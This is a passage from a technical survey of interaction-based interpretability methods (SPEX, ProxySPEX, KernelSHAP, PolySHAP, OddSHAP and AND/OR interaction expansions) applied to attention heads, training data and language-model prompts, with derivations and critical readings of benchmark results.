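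The method's features can also be attention heads, the components of a transformer that pass information between positions in the text. Butler and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They removed heads by setting their outputs to zero and scaled up the remaining heads in the layer to compensate. The value function was the model's accuracy on 120 US history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They studied three groups of three layers, with 96 heads and 5,000 random masks per group.

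The aim was to prune heads without losing accuracy. Because the surrogate is a short polynomial, choosing the best heads to keep can be written as an integer linear program. Each AND term gets a 0/1 variable, and constraints make it equal 1 exactly when all the heads in the term are kept. For a pair of heads, the constraints are $y_{12} \le x_1$, $y_{12} \le x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 1 + y_{12}$.

ProxySPEX did better on the 111 held-out questions than either LASSO or the best of 5,000 random choices of heads, for all three layer groups and with 50%, 66% or 83% of the heads kept. The margins on the poster range from 1 to 11 percentage points, but six of the nine are four points or less, and a single question is worth 0.9 points. It is encouraging that ProxySPEX won all nine comparisons, but they share the same questions, so they are not independent.

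The coefficients also show how the heads combine:

| Layers | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

The percentages are shares of the surrogate's squared coefficients. In the last three layers, four fifths of the interaction share comes from heads in the same layer, although only a third of head pairs share a layer. The scaling step could create some of this, because it makes each head's contribution depend on how many others in its layer remain. But it applies to all three groups, so it cannot by itself explain the rise from 8% to 39%.

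### Training images as features

For data attribution, a mask chooses which examples to train on, so every model run requires a full training run. Butler and colleagues used 300,000 existing networks, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Relative to $n\log_2 n$, this number of runs is less than a fifth of the smallest budget in the text experiments. The value function was the network's score for the correct class of one test image, minus its highest score for a wrong class.

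Butler and colleagues looked for synergy, where training images help more together than separately, and redundancy, where they help less. For one test image of a car, the strongest synergy involved a sports car, a yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle. They suggest that the sports car shares the test car's low chassis, the truck its boxy shape and the delivery vehicle its horizontal stripe. For a horse, a redundant group consisted of dogs with similar silhouettes.

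These groups are plausible, but the paper reports no $R^2$ for the surrogates and no retraining without the selected images. With 1.25 billion pairs of training images, some pairs will look strong by chance.

Another difficulty is that Butler and colleagues rank groups by AND coefficients. These describe what a group adds when no other training images are present, but every network in the data had trained on about 25,000 images. They acknowledge that the ranking is a heuristic, and that larger interactions made one pair of redundant birds appear synergistic for a frog. The Banzhaf interaction index would instead describe a group's effect within a typical half of the dataset.

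### Neurons and the patterns that occur

When removing heads or training images, the experimenter can choose any mask. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) instead uses the on/off states of a layer's neurons as they occur on real inputs. It sets the function to zero for every pattern that never occurs, then searches for the function's large Fourier coefficients with a version of the Goldreich–Levin algorithm.

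The missing patterns cause the kind of ambiguity described earlier for dependent features. In one of their examples, only four of the 32 possible patterns of five neurons occur. Neurons 3 and 4 always agree with each other, with the parity of neurons 1 and 2, and with the output, while neuron 5 never changes. Eight sets then have the same coefficient, 1/8, including {3}, {1, 2} and the set of all five neurons. An analyst could easily mistake this for a five-way interaction, even though neuron 3 alone predicts the output perfectly. Their algorithm therefore rejects a neuron if the ones already chosen make it redundant.

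They applied it to layer 10 of a RoBERTa model that classifies emotions and found sets of up to four neurons. Changing at least one of these sets altered the predicted emotion for 32.4% of 6,400 sentences. Changing a whole set gave a different result from changing single neurons in only 0.96% of cases, so an analyst who looked only at single neurons in this layer would have missed very little. In one of those cases, changing neuron 700 alone altered the prediction, but changing it together with neurons 436 and 744 did not.

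### When single effects are enough

In March 2026, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, set out to find the heads that Llama-3.1-8B needs for mathematics. They fitted a LASSO with one coefficient per head and treated interactions as noise. To compare methods, they removed the five top-ranked heads and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), on arithmetic and on general language tasks:

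| Method | Runs | Heads searched | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 500 | 96 | −41.9 | −61.2 | +4.7 |
| Single effects | 300 | 1,024 | −41.1 | −61.2 | −1.1 |
| Single effects | 100 | 1,024 | −34.1 | −46.1 | −1.0 |

The single-effect method searched the whole model and did as well as ProxySPEX with fewer runs. ProxySPEX searched only layers 14 to 16, which happen to contain the two most important heads, and had a tenth of the runs that Butler and colleagues had used for a group of that size. The comparison may understate how well the single-effect method works, since elsewhere in the paper it averaged a loss of 52.4 points on GSM8K with 300 runs.

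This task suits methods that estimate single-head effects, since one head alone accounts for 28 of the 48 points lost in one of their tests. The masks also stay close to the full model, each removing about 20 of the 1,024 heads with the chosen settings. A given pair is almost never absent together in 100 such masks, so interactions interfere little with the estimates but are also hard to learn about. ProxySPEX removes half of the heads it studies, which suits heavy pruning but works poorly for finding the few heads that an intact model relies on.

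Choosing heads by their individual effects worked less well for rhyming. A greedy search that remeasures every head after each removal found five heads whose removal lowered the score by 59 points. Removing the five heads with the largest individual effects lowered it by 43, and removing the five chosen by the LASSO lowered it by 35. The LASSO used only 100 runs, so some of its shortfall is probably sampling error. The gap between the greedy search and the ranking by individual effects suggests that some heads matter more once others are removed.

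Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, found a clearer case in GPT-2. They studied ten attention heads that help the model identify who receives something in a sentence with two names, and ran the model with all 1,024 masks of those heads. Some heads had almost no effect individually but interacted strongly with another head, and others served as backups for one another. Ranking heads by their individual effects would miss the first kind and undervalue the second.

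A threshold can look like an interaction, however. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models that see an image contradicting what they learned in training. Removing 21 heads together from Qwen-VL 7B changed many answers, and for 85.5% of those, removing any single head was not enough to change the answer. Single removals still moved the underlying score by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Even if these effects simply add up, the answer changes only when their sum crosses the decision boundary. Accuracy, which Butler and colleagues used for the history questions, has the same problem, so part of the interaction they measured may come from the use of accuracy. Measuring underlying scores or log-probabilities instead avoids this.

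Checking directly whether two components interact takes four runs: one with the model intact, one with each component removed, and one with both removed. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) did this for attention heads and groups of neurons in medical language models. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 24% smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which indicates redundancy. In the other models the differences were small, and the paper does not interpret them without replication.

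If the aim is to find a few dominant components and this check shows little interaction among them, a linear fit is enough and needs far fewer runs. Modelling interactions is worth the extra runs for removing many parts at once, predicting the output under heavy masking, or finding parts that can replace one another. The four-run check can identify such replacements only if one already suspects the right pair. Finding unknown pairs among hundreds of parts still takes a search method like SPEX or ProxySPEX.

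## Estimating Shapley values by fitting a polynomial

A surrogate can fit the model very poorly and still have exactly the same Shapley values, provided it is the best fit of its kind under a particular set of weights. KernelSHAP, the sampling method used as a baseline in several earlier sections, relies on this.

### KernelSHAP as a regression

KernelSHAP fits a polynomial of degree 1, $g = c_0 + c_1x_1 + \dots + c_nx_n$. It requires g to equal f at the empty and full masks. Over the other masks, it minimizes

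$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} w_S\,\bigl(f(S)-g(S)\bigr)^2, \qquad w_S = \frac{1}{|S|\,(n-|S|)\binom{n}{|S|}} .$$

These are the Faith-Shap weights, up to a constant factor. Charnes and co-authors proved in 1988 that the slopes $c_i$ of the best fit over all masks are the Shapley values.

To see why, move a small amount from $c_j$ to $c_i$, which preserves the constraint. At the minimum this can't reduce the error, so the weighted errors f − g must have the same sum over the masks that keep i but not j as over those that keep j but not i. Solving for the slopes gives

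$$c_i - c_j = n\sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} w_{T\cup\{i\}}\,\bigl[f(T\cup\{i\}) - f(T\cup\{j\})\bigr].$$

The Shapley values have the same pairwise differences as the slopes. In $\phi_i - \phi_j$, the output $f(T\cup\{i\})$ appears twice, once when $i$ joins $T$ and once when $j$ joins $T\cup\{i\}$, and the two weights add up to $n\,w_{T\cup\{i\}}$. The slopes and the Shapley values also have the same total, $f(N) - f(\varnothing)$, so they are equal.

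For the three-word function $-3x_1 - 3x_2 + 2x_3 + 8x_1x_2 + 3x_1x_2x_3$, the best fit is $2x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, the additive function from an earlier section that has the same Shapley values. It matches the original function at the empty and full masks but is wrong at the other six.

The weights and the constraint are essential. For the majority vote of 1,001 features, the best cubic fit with equal weights on all masks gave badly wrong Shapley values, but KernelSHAP's regression over all masks gives the correct ones.

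In practice, KernelSHAP samples m masks and solves the regression on those, dividing each weight by the probability of drawing that mask. The original version draws masks in proportion to their weights, so with 100 features, about a fifth of the masks keep only 1 feature or all but 1. LeverageSHAP, a variant by Musco and Witter, makes every mask size equally likely.

### Adding interaction terms

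In January 2026, Fumagalli and colleagues extended the regression to PolySHAP. The user chooses any set of AND terms to add to the single features. PolySHAP fits the larger polynomial with the same weights and constraint, then splits each coefficient equally among the features in its term. The table shows the best fits to the three-word function over all masks:

| Interactions included | Fitted polynomial | Shapley values | Weighted squared error |
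|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ | 2, 2, 3 | 21.2 |
| never, impress | $-1.5x_1 + 2x_2 - 0.5x_3 + 7x_1x_3$ | 2, 2, 3 | 13 |
| never, fails | $-3.5x_1 - 3.5x_2 + 3x_3 + 11x_1x_2$ | 2, 2, 3 | 1 |
| All pairs | $-3.5x_1 - 3.5x_2 + 1.5x_3 + 9.5x_1x_2 + 1.5x_1x_3 + 1.5x_2x_3$ | 2, 2, 3 | 0.25 |

The second row includes the wrong pair, but its Shapley values are still exact. "Never" and "impress" have an AND coefficient of 0 in f. The fit gives them 7 because their term compensates for the missing ones.

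This holds for any f and any choice of terms. A least-squares fit projects f onto a set of functions by finding the function in that set closest to f. The additive functions that match f at the empty and full masks are a subset of the polynomials that match f there. Projecting f onto the larger set and then onto the smaller one gives the same result as projecting straight onto the smaller one. Similarly, one can find the point on a floor line closest to a point above the floor by first dropping that point straight down to the floor and then moving to the nearest point on the line. The fitted polynomial and f therefore have the same best additive fit, and so the same Shapley values.

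### What a limited number of runs guarantees

The theorem requires the model's outputs on all $2^n$ masks, which are enough to compute the Shapley values directly. Two weaker guarantees apply to sampled masks.

The first is consistency, which means that the estimates approach the Shapley values as the sample grows. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that KernelSHAP's error is approximately normal in large samples, with a standard deviation that shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. They also give a formula for that standard deviation, so users can estimate it from the same runs and report it as an error bar. In their example with four features, the formula was accurate with 256 draws, though this is an easy test because KernelSHAP had only 14 masks to draw from. They add that the estimates can't be called unbiased, because there is always some chance that the sampled masks don't determine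 a unique solution.

A surrogate fitted without these weights and this constraint is not guaranteed to be consistent. For example, the Shapley values of a boosted-tree surrogate can stay wrong no matter how many runs it is trained on.

The second guarantee covers accuracy at a given budget. Musco and Witter proved it for masks drawn with suitable probabilities, called leverage scores. To fit a polynomial with t terms, it is enough to take a number of masks of order

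$$t\log\frac{t}{\delta} + \frac{t}{\varepsilon\delta} .$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted squared error of the fit is then at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible. Because the additive fit is a projection, the mean squared error of the Shapley values is at most ε times that smallest error. For the polynomials in the table and ε = 0.1, this bound is 2.1 with no interactions, 0.1 with "never" and "fails", and 0.025 with all pairs.

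Adding terms therefore helps by leaving less of f unfitted. If the terms fit f exactly, any sample that determined the coefficients would give the exact Shapley values. But with a fixed budget, ε grows with the number of terms, so adding many terms that fit little more of f makes the bound worse.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion for large samples. It shows that for many estimators, including KernelSHAP, the leading part of the mean squared error is a suitably weighted variance of the unfitted part, divided by $m$. The number of terms affects only a remainder that shrinks like $1/m^2$. That remainder becomes negligible when $m$ is of order $n\log^4 n$ for KernelSHAP and $n\log^2 n$ for LeverageSHAP. Neither rate comes with a constant, so we can't use them to calculate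 how many runs 100 features need.

Musco and Witter's guarantee doesn't strictly cover PolySHAP in practice, because Fumagalli and colleagues draw masks with LeverageSHAP's probabilities. They found these to be close, but not identical, to the probabilities the guarantee requires for polynomials with interactions.

### Querying each mask with its complement

Most good estimators use paired sampling. Whenever they run the model on a mask, they also run it on the complement, which keeps exactly the features the mask removes. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) attributes the benefit to a negative correlation between the two outputs. This is the usual explanation for such methods, but it doesn't account for how well paired sampling works here.

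Mayer and Wüthrich found that paired KernelSHAP gives the exact Shapley values of a degree-2 function from any n − 1 linearly independent masks and their complements. With 100 features, this takes 200 runs, including the empty and full masks, even though the function can have up to 5,051 coefficients.

An even simpler method gets the same answer from the same number of runs by restoring the features in any order, then in the reverse order, and averaging each feature's two changes. For the three-word function without its three-word term, restoring "never", "fails" and "impress" in that order gives changes of −3, 5 and 2. In the reverse order, "never" adds 5, "fails" −3 and "impress" 2. The averages are 1, 1 and 2, which are the Shapley values. Each pair term goes to whichever member comes second, so each member receives it once across the two orders. With the three-word term included, the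 averages are 2.5, 1 and 3.5 instead of 2, 2 and 3, because that term goes to the last word and "fails" is in the middle both times.

To see what pairing does for other functions, split f into two parts:

$$f_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{f(S)-f(N\setminus S)}{2}, \qquad f_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{f(S)+f(N\setminus S)}{2}.$$

Switching to the complement reverses the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged.

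The even part has Shapley value zero for every feature. Suppose feature i returns just after the features in P. In the reverse order it returns just after all the features outside P other than itself. The two changes in an even function g are

$$g(P\cup\{i\}) - g(P) \quad\text{and}\quad g(N\setminus P) - g(N\setminus(P\cup\{i\})) = g(P) - g(P\cup\{i\}),$$

which cancel. Every order has a reverse, so the average over all orders is zero.

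In the parity basis, the even part consists of the terms for sets of even size, which is why only odd sizes appeared in the formula for Shapley values from Fourier coefficients. The even-sized terms account for 62% of the variance of the three-word function over random masks, but they don't affect its Shapley values.

Pairing keeps the even part out of the estimate. Let o and e be a polynomial's errors on the odd and even parts at some mask. At the complement they are −o and e, and the two masks have equal weight, so their squared errors add up to

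$$(o+e)^2 + (-o+e)^2 = 2o^2 + 2e^2 .$$

Pairing removes the cross terms between the odd and even parts, so the regression separates into a problem for each part. Without pairing, any even part that the polynomial doesn't fit adds noise to the Shapley value estimates.

Adding all pairwise interaction terms to a paired KernelSHAP fit therefore doesn't change the estimated Shapley values, because it adds only even parity terms. Fumagalli and colleagues proved this case when they introduced PolySHAP, and conjectured that the same holds when going from any odd degree to the next even one. The separation argument, which Fumagalli and colleagues published a month later with OddSHAP, proves the conjecture.

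Pairing uses two runs to get only one equation for the odd part. If f is additive, the second run of each pair is wasted. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never increases the large-sample variance, but they compare equal numbers of pairs and single masks, so the paired version gets twice as many runs.

### OddSHAP

A polynomial with all triples of 100 features has 166,750 terms, too many for most budgets. OddSHAP chooses a few and leaves out the even ones entirely:

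1. Run the model on complementary pairs of masks, with every size equally likely.
2. Fit boosted trees to the outputs and compute their Fourier coefficients, as ProxySPEX does.
3. Keep the constant, the single-feature terms and the largest odd-sized interactions, up to about one term for every ten runs.
4. Fit these terms to the half-differences $[f(S) - f(N\setminus S)]/2$, with KernelSHAP's weights and constraint.
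5. Compute the Shapley values from the fitted coefficients.

With 100 features and 10,000 runs, this means about 900 interactions and 5,000 equations. By the same projection argument, the result would be exact if the fit used all masks, whichever interactions the trees selected, so a bad selection reduces accuracy only when the fit uses a limited number of masks.

With fewer than ten runs per feature, OddSHAP returns the Shapley values of the boosted trees themselves. These estimates are not consistent, but boosted trees are more stable than a regression with too few equations.

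### Errors on benchmark models

Fumagalli and colleagues tested PolySHAP on 15 value functions with 8 to 101 features, using up to 20,000 model runs for each of 30 inputs. The models were random forests on tabular data, image classifiers, and DistilBERT on 14-word review excerpts. With paired masks, including terms for all triples of features reduced mean squared error relative to KernelSHAP by a factor of about 140 on house prices (8 features) and 1,900 on another real-estate dataset (15 features). On DistilBERT, the error fell by only a quarter. With 60 or more features, the budget allowed terms for only a few triples, and the gains were modest.

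The OddSHAP experiments used eight value functions, again with 30 inputs each. The table gives mean squared errors at about 100 runs per feature, divided by LeverageSHAP's, so numbers below 1 are improvements. "Corrected trees" is RegressionMSR, which adds an estimate of the Shapley values of the part of the value function that the trees failed to fit.

| Data (features) | Runs | PolySHAP, all triples | Trees alone | Corrected trees | OddSHAP |
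|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, DistilBERT (14) | 1,440 | 1.04 | 4.7 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Real estate (15) | 1,722 | 0.0009 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.0015 |
| Images, vision transformer (16) | 1,705 | 1.09 | 1.3 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Breast cancer (30) | 2,281 | 1.25 | 13 | 9.4 | 0.13 |
| Synthetic, independent (60) | 5,521 | – | 1.9 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Synthetic, correlated (60) | 5,521 | – | 12 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
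| Health survey (79) | 5,864 | – | 1.1 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Crime rates (101) | 11,126 | – | 7.1 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

OddSHAP is the most accurate method in this benchmark on the five largest problems. But all six models for tabular data are boosted trees, which suits OddSHAP because it uses boosted trees to find interactions. On the two neural networks, corrected trees had somewhat lower average errors than OddSHAP. Neither network has more than 16 features, so we can't tell from this benchmark whether OddSHAP's advantage on large problems extends to language models with long prompts.

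Fixed designs can do better when the degree is low. A method by Zhou and co-authors uses a predetermined set of masks, whose number grows like $n^2$, and assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. Its error was less than a sixth of OddSHAP's on the breast cancer data, but 35 to 41 times OddSHAP's on the two neural networks, which have substantial higher-order terms.

### When extra terms hurt

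Three of the four PolySHAP results in the table are slightly worse than fitting with no interaction terms. For the breast cancer data, the fit must estimate coefficients for 30 single features and 4,060 triples from about 1,140 equations, one per pair of masks.

The damage can be much greater without pairing. On the health survey, a polynomial with all feature pairs has 3,160 terms. Fitted to 3,174 runs, it had 20 times KernelSHAP's error, while one with half the pairs had less than half of KernelSHAP's error. On DistilBERT, going from three-word to four-word terms increased the error more than fiftyfold. When there are barely more runs than terms, the regression adjusts its coefficients to match, at the sampled masks, the parts of the model's output that the polynomial can't represent, which makes it very inaccurate at other masks.

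OddSHAP's limit of one term per ten runs is meant to prevent this. With 10,000 runs, it reduced the error at least sixfold compared with using no interactions, and 62-fold on the breast cancer data. Allowing one term per two runs lost some of these gains. The variant that selected only odd terms without pairing the masks did worst, as one would expect if the unfitted even part acts as noise.

Extra terms also take time to fit. This hardly matters for a vision transformer, because the model runs take far longer than the regressions. But OddSHAP's fitting time grows with the cube of the number of runs, because the number of terms grows too. Beyond 10,000 runs, the regression takes up nearly all of OddSHAP's computing time, excluding the model runs, and Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions. When they simulated a model that takes only a millisecond per run, OddSHAP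 was still more accurate than the other methods for the same total time.

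## Small sets of AND and OR terms in language models

Most of the methods so far use a short expansion as a means to an end, usually attributions. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes a stronger claim, developed over more than 20 papers. It argues that well-trained networks normally have short AND expansions, and that the terms are the basic patterns a network uses to reach its output. (The group calls every term an interaction, even one with a single feature.)

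### Splitting the output in two

Describing redundant features can take many AND terms. If a review calls the service "terrible" and the food "awful", either word is enough to make it negative. Expressing an OR of ten such words takes 1,023 AND terms. The group therefore also uses OR terms, which equal 1 when the mask keeps at least one feature in the set.

To find both kinds of term, the group writes the value function as a sum of two parts, $f_{\text{and}} = f/2 + \gamma$ and $f_{\text{or}} = f/2 - \gamma$, where γ is an adjustable number for each mask. The coefficients are then

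$$a(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|} f_{\text{and}}(T), \qquad o(S) = -\sum_{T \subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|} f_{\text{or}}(N\setminus T).$$

The first formula is the usual one for AND coefficients. The second starts from the full input instead of the empty one, so T is the set of features to remove. Together with the constant f(∅), the two lists reproduce f exactly at every mask for any γ. An optimizer then chooses γ to minimize the sum of the absolute coefficients.

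For the three-word function $-3x_1 - 3x_2 + 2x_3 + 8x_1x_2 + 3x_1x_2x_3$, the absolute AND coefficients add up to 19. The best split gives

$$f = -3\,[1\text{ or }2] + 2x_3 + 5x_1x_2 + 3x_1x_2x_3,$$

with a total of 13 and one term fewer. "Never" and "fails" no longer have separate effects. Having at least one of them lowers the score by 3, and having both raises it by 5. The Shapley value of "never" is still −3/2 + 5/2 + 3/3 = 2.

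### The sparsity theorem

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove a theorem about AND terms alone. Let g(m) be the average of f(S) − f(∅) over all masks that keep m of the n features. The theorem has three conditions:

1. No AND term has more than M features, for some M below n.
2. g(m) never falls as m grows, so the model is on average more confident when it sees more of the input.
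3. Confidence does not collapse under masking: for some constant p and all m′ ≤ m, $g(m') \ge (m'/m)^p\, g(m)$.

Let $A_k$ be the sum of the coefficients of all sets of size k. A random mask that keeps m features includes a given set of size k with probability $\binom{m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, so

$$g(m) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{\binom{m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,A_k .$$

This is a polynomial in m of degree at most M. The second and third conditions keep it between 0 and $n^p g(1)$, which limits how large each $A_k$ can be. Ren and colleagues conclude that $A_k$ grows like $n^{p+\delta}$, where the correction δ depends on the coefficients.

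To get from a sum to a count, call a term salient if its coefficient is at least τ in size, and let $\eta_k$ be the share of the k-feature effects that survives cancellation between positive and negative terms. The number of salient terms with k features is then at most

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{|S|=k}|a(S)| = \frac{|A_k|}{\tau\,|\eta_k|}, \qquad\text{which grows like}\qquad \frac{n^{p+\delta}}{\tau\,|\eta_k|} .$$

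The expression on the left bounds the count for any function. The three conditions limit only $A_k$, so the theorem gives sparsity only if there is little cancellation.

Without that extra assumption, a function can meet all three conditions and still be dense. One example is a function of 100 features with coefficient 1 on each single feature, 1 on half of the 4,950 pairs, and −1 on the other half. The pair terms cancel on average, so g(m) = m, and the conditions hold with M = 2 and p = 1. Yet all 5,050 terms of degree 1 or 2 have nonzero coefficients of equal magnitude.

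Ren and colleagues treat heavy cancellation as a separate case, saying that salient terms remain a small minority unless $\eta_k$ is exponentially small. This is too optimistic for pairs, because with p = 1 and $\eta_2 = 1/n$ the bound already grows like n², as fast as the number of pairs.

The conditions also exclude some very sparse functions. The single term $x_1x_2$ violates the third condition for every p, because g(1) is 0 and g(2) is positive.

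### Do language models meet the conditions?

Ren and colleagues tested three language models on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They chose ten words per sentence, ran the models on all 1,024 ways of masking those words, and counted a term as salient if its coefficient exceeded 5% of the largest one.

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that meet condition 2 | 90% | 85% | 87% |
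| Salient terms in those sentences | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Salient terms in the other sentences | 43 | 80 | 66 |
| Theoretical bound | 198 | 293 | 184 |

These counts show structure, because roughly two thirds of the coefficients would pass the same threshold if the 1,024 outputs were independent random numbers. Sentences that violate the second condition have more salient terms, but under a tenth of the total.

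The argument for the first condition is that an AND of 100 words would switch off whenever any one of them was missing, and a network is unlikely to learn such a fragile pattern. In the tests, coefficients of large sets were usually close to zero. But the comparison with the bound used M = 9, which rules out only one of the 1,023 non-empty sets. Redundancy violates this condition, since an OR of many words has AND terms of every size. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest treating a large OR as one concept and removing it first.

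The second condition fails in sentences where words reverse one another's meaning. In the three-word example, g(1) is −4/3, g(2) is 0 and g(3) is 7, so the average score falls before it rises. The condition also fails for parity, which Ren and colleagues exclude as atypical.

For the third condition, the measured p was around 0.9 to 1.5. At p = 1.5, masks that keep half the words must retain at least 35% of the average gain in score. This seems reasonable for ten words in a short passage, but less plausible for a question whose answer needs two particular sentences out of 128, because a mask that keeps a single sentence gains almost nothing.

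Nobody has shown that cancellation is mild, and the group's later work suggests it is not. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found many terms in language models that involve large sets and almost completely cancel one another. The 2026 papers also apply the theorem to $f_{\text{and}}$ and $f_{\text{or}}$, although the conditions were tested on $f$ itself.

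### Three studies from 2026

Three papers from 2026 use these terms to study language models. Zhang's group wrote the one on fine-tuning. The other two come from Tongji University, where their corresponding author, Wen Shen, also co-wrote the sparsity theorem.

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how models react to trivial formatting changes, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher.

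| | Prompt sensitivity | Fine-tuning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 50, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | 5, with 3 to 8 billion | 7 students, with 0.1 to 7 billion |
| Features | 13 in the worked examples | about 10 | 13, fewer in some examples |
| Kinds of term | AND and OR | AND and OR | AND only |
| Terms kept | top 3% or 5% | typically 50 to 150 | top 5%, 10% or 15%, to compare models |
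| Error over all masks | "minimal", shown in plots | concentrated near zero, shown in histograms | not reported |

With 13 features there are 8,192 masks and about 16,000 AND and OR terms, so the top 3% is about 490 terms and the top 5% about 820. These sets compress the 8,192 outputs, but they are still far larger than a handful of patterns. A matching error is informative only when most terms have been dropped, because the complete list matches any function perfectly, even a table of random numbers.

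Qin and colleagues tested prompt sensitivity by applying five prompt formats to multiple-choice questions and comparing the coefficients of salient terms. Their measure divides the change in a coefficient by the average of its two absolute values. It is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the term vanishes or reverses its sign. Model averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. A coefficient that shrinks by nearly 80% scores 1.27. In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the coefficient for "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, while the one for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. Most salient terms were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

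Instruction tuning, larger models, dense architectures and worked examples in the prompt were each associated with greater stability. The gains were largest for terms with few words, and terms with many words remained unstable.

Part of this pattern may arise because, as explained earlier, noise in the outputs affects the coefficients of larger sets more. If a new format shifted every output by a small independent amount, the coefficient of a nine-word set would change about 11 times as much as that of a pair. Terms for large sets would then look unstable even if the format had a similarly small effect on the model's output for every mask.

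**Fine-tuning.** Zhang and colleagues tracked terms while they fine-tuned models to classify emotions, answer legal questions and follow instructions. Early training mostly removed terms with many words. The effects of these terms cancelled out, and a second model didn't share them. The remaining terms involved few words, and in most cases more than half of them, weighted by size, also appeared in the second model with the same sign. Later training added many large, cancelling terms as the gap between training and test loss widened. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise, that this phase is very short, and that new terms appearing can indicate when to stop training.

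"Very short" here means about 1,000 steps of 64 examples each, or up to 64,000 examples. This is more than one full pass through the 58,000 comments in the emotion dataset. The whole run lasted 30 passes, so later overfitting is unsurprising.

The definitions also favour the surviving terms. A term counts as preserved only if it stays above the threshold at every checkpoint, so preserved terms tend to have large coefficients. A term that starts above the threshold, drops below it once and then returns counts as newly emerged, even though the model had it from the start.

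Wang and colleagues compared six distillation methods on GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA models. Distilled students had more coefficients near zero than undistilled ones, and they usually shared more of the teacher's strongest terms. For LLaMA-7B, the overlap between the student's and teacher's strongest 10% of terms was 21% without distillation, 32% with the best method and about 22% with another, compared with 10% expected by chance. No student in the study shared more than a third of its teacher's strongest 10%.

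These results fit poorly with the claim that sparsity is universal. Wang and colleagues describe the coefficients of undistilled models, including OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, as relatively flat. Ren and colleagues had found those two models to be sparse. The two studies used different texts and numbers of words, and Wang and colleagues scored whole answers.

Even the distilled models were only moderately sparse. Wang and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all terms are equally large and close to 1 when a few dominate. For terms containing at least a third of the words, the coefficient ranged from 0.48 to 0.61 in the distilled GPT-2 models. For comparison, it is 0.41 for the absolute values of draws from a normal distribution, and it would be 0.95 if 5% of the terms shared all the weight equally.

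### From ten words to a thousand

All of these studies choose a few words and leave the rest of the prompt in place. Let K be the chosen words. The AND coefficient of a set S within K is then

$$a_K(S) = \sum_{B \subseteq N\setminus K} a(S \cup B),$$

where a refers to the expansion over the whole prompt. A term with 20 words, three of them in K, shows up as a three-word term, and many separate terms can merge into one.

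The small number of terms may also reflect low degree instead of sparsity. If every word and every pair of words in a 1,000-word prompt has its own effect, the full expansion has 500,500 terms. But if we choose ten words, at most 55 terms remain, about 5% of the possible 1,023. Ren and colleagues found averages of 29 to 51 in the sentences that met their second condition. For 13 words, an expansion with every set of up to three words would have 377 terms, fewer than the 490 to 820 that Qin and colleagues kept. We can't tell from counts like these whether the number of terms would stay small in a long prompt or grow with the square or cube of its length.

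Zhang and colleagues reply that language models usually rely on a few salient pieces of text, so fewer than ten are often enough for a faithful explanation. They add that features can be phrases or sentences, and that a sample of words is enough to estimate how terms are distributed over set sizes. Qin and colleagues repeated their analysis on open-ended instructions, with phrases as features and common words left in place, and reached the same conclusions.

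Both papers also suggest SPEX and ProxySPEX for longer inputs. These methods could test the claim, because one can check their surrogates on fresh masks. The evidence so far is mixed, since the short lists of parity terms that SPEX found for the longest reviews left a good part of the variance unexplained. Nobody has run the corresponding test with AND and OR terms on prompts of that length.

### More than one shortest list

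There are about twice as many AND and OR terms as masks, so many different lists describe the same function. Any function, even a random one, has a list of minimum total size in which about half of the coefficients are zero. Reporting a list's length as a percentage of all AND and OR terms therefore makes the list look shorter than it is, because the top 3% of terms equals about 6% of the number of outputs.

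Minimizing the total size doesn't always settle which list to use. Since $x_1x_2 + [1\text{ or }2] = x_1 + x_2$, we can write the additive function $x_1 + x_2$ as

$$(1-t)(x_1 + x_2) + t\,x_1x_2 + t\,[1\text{ or }2]$$

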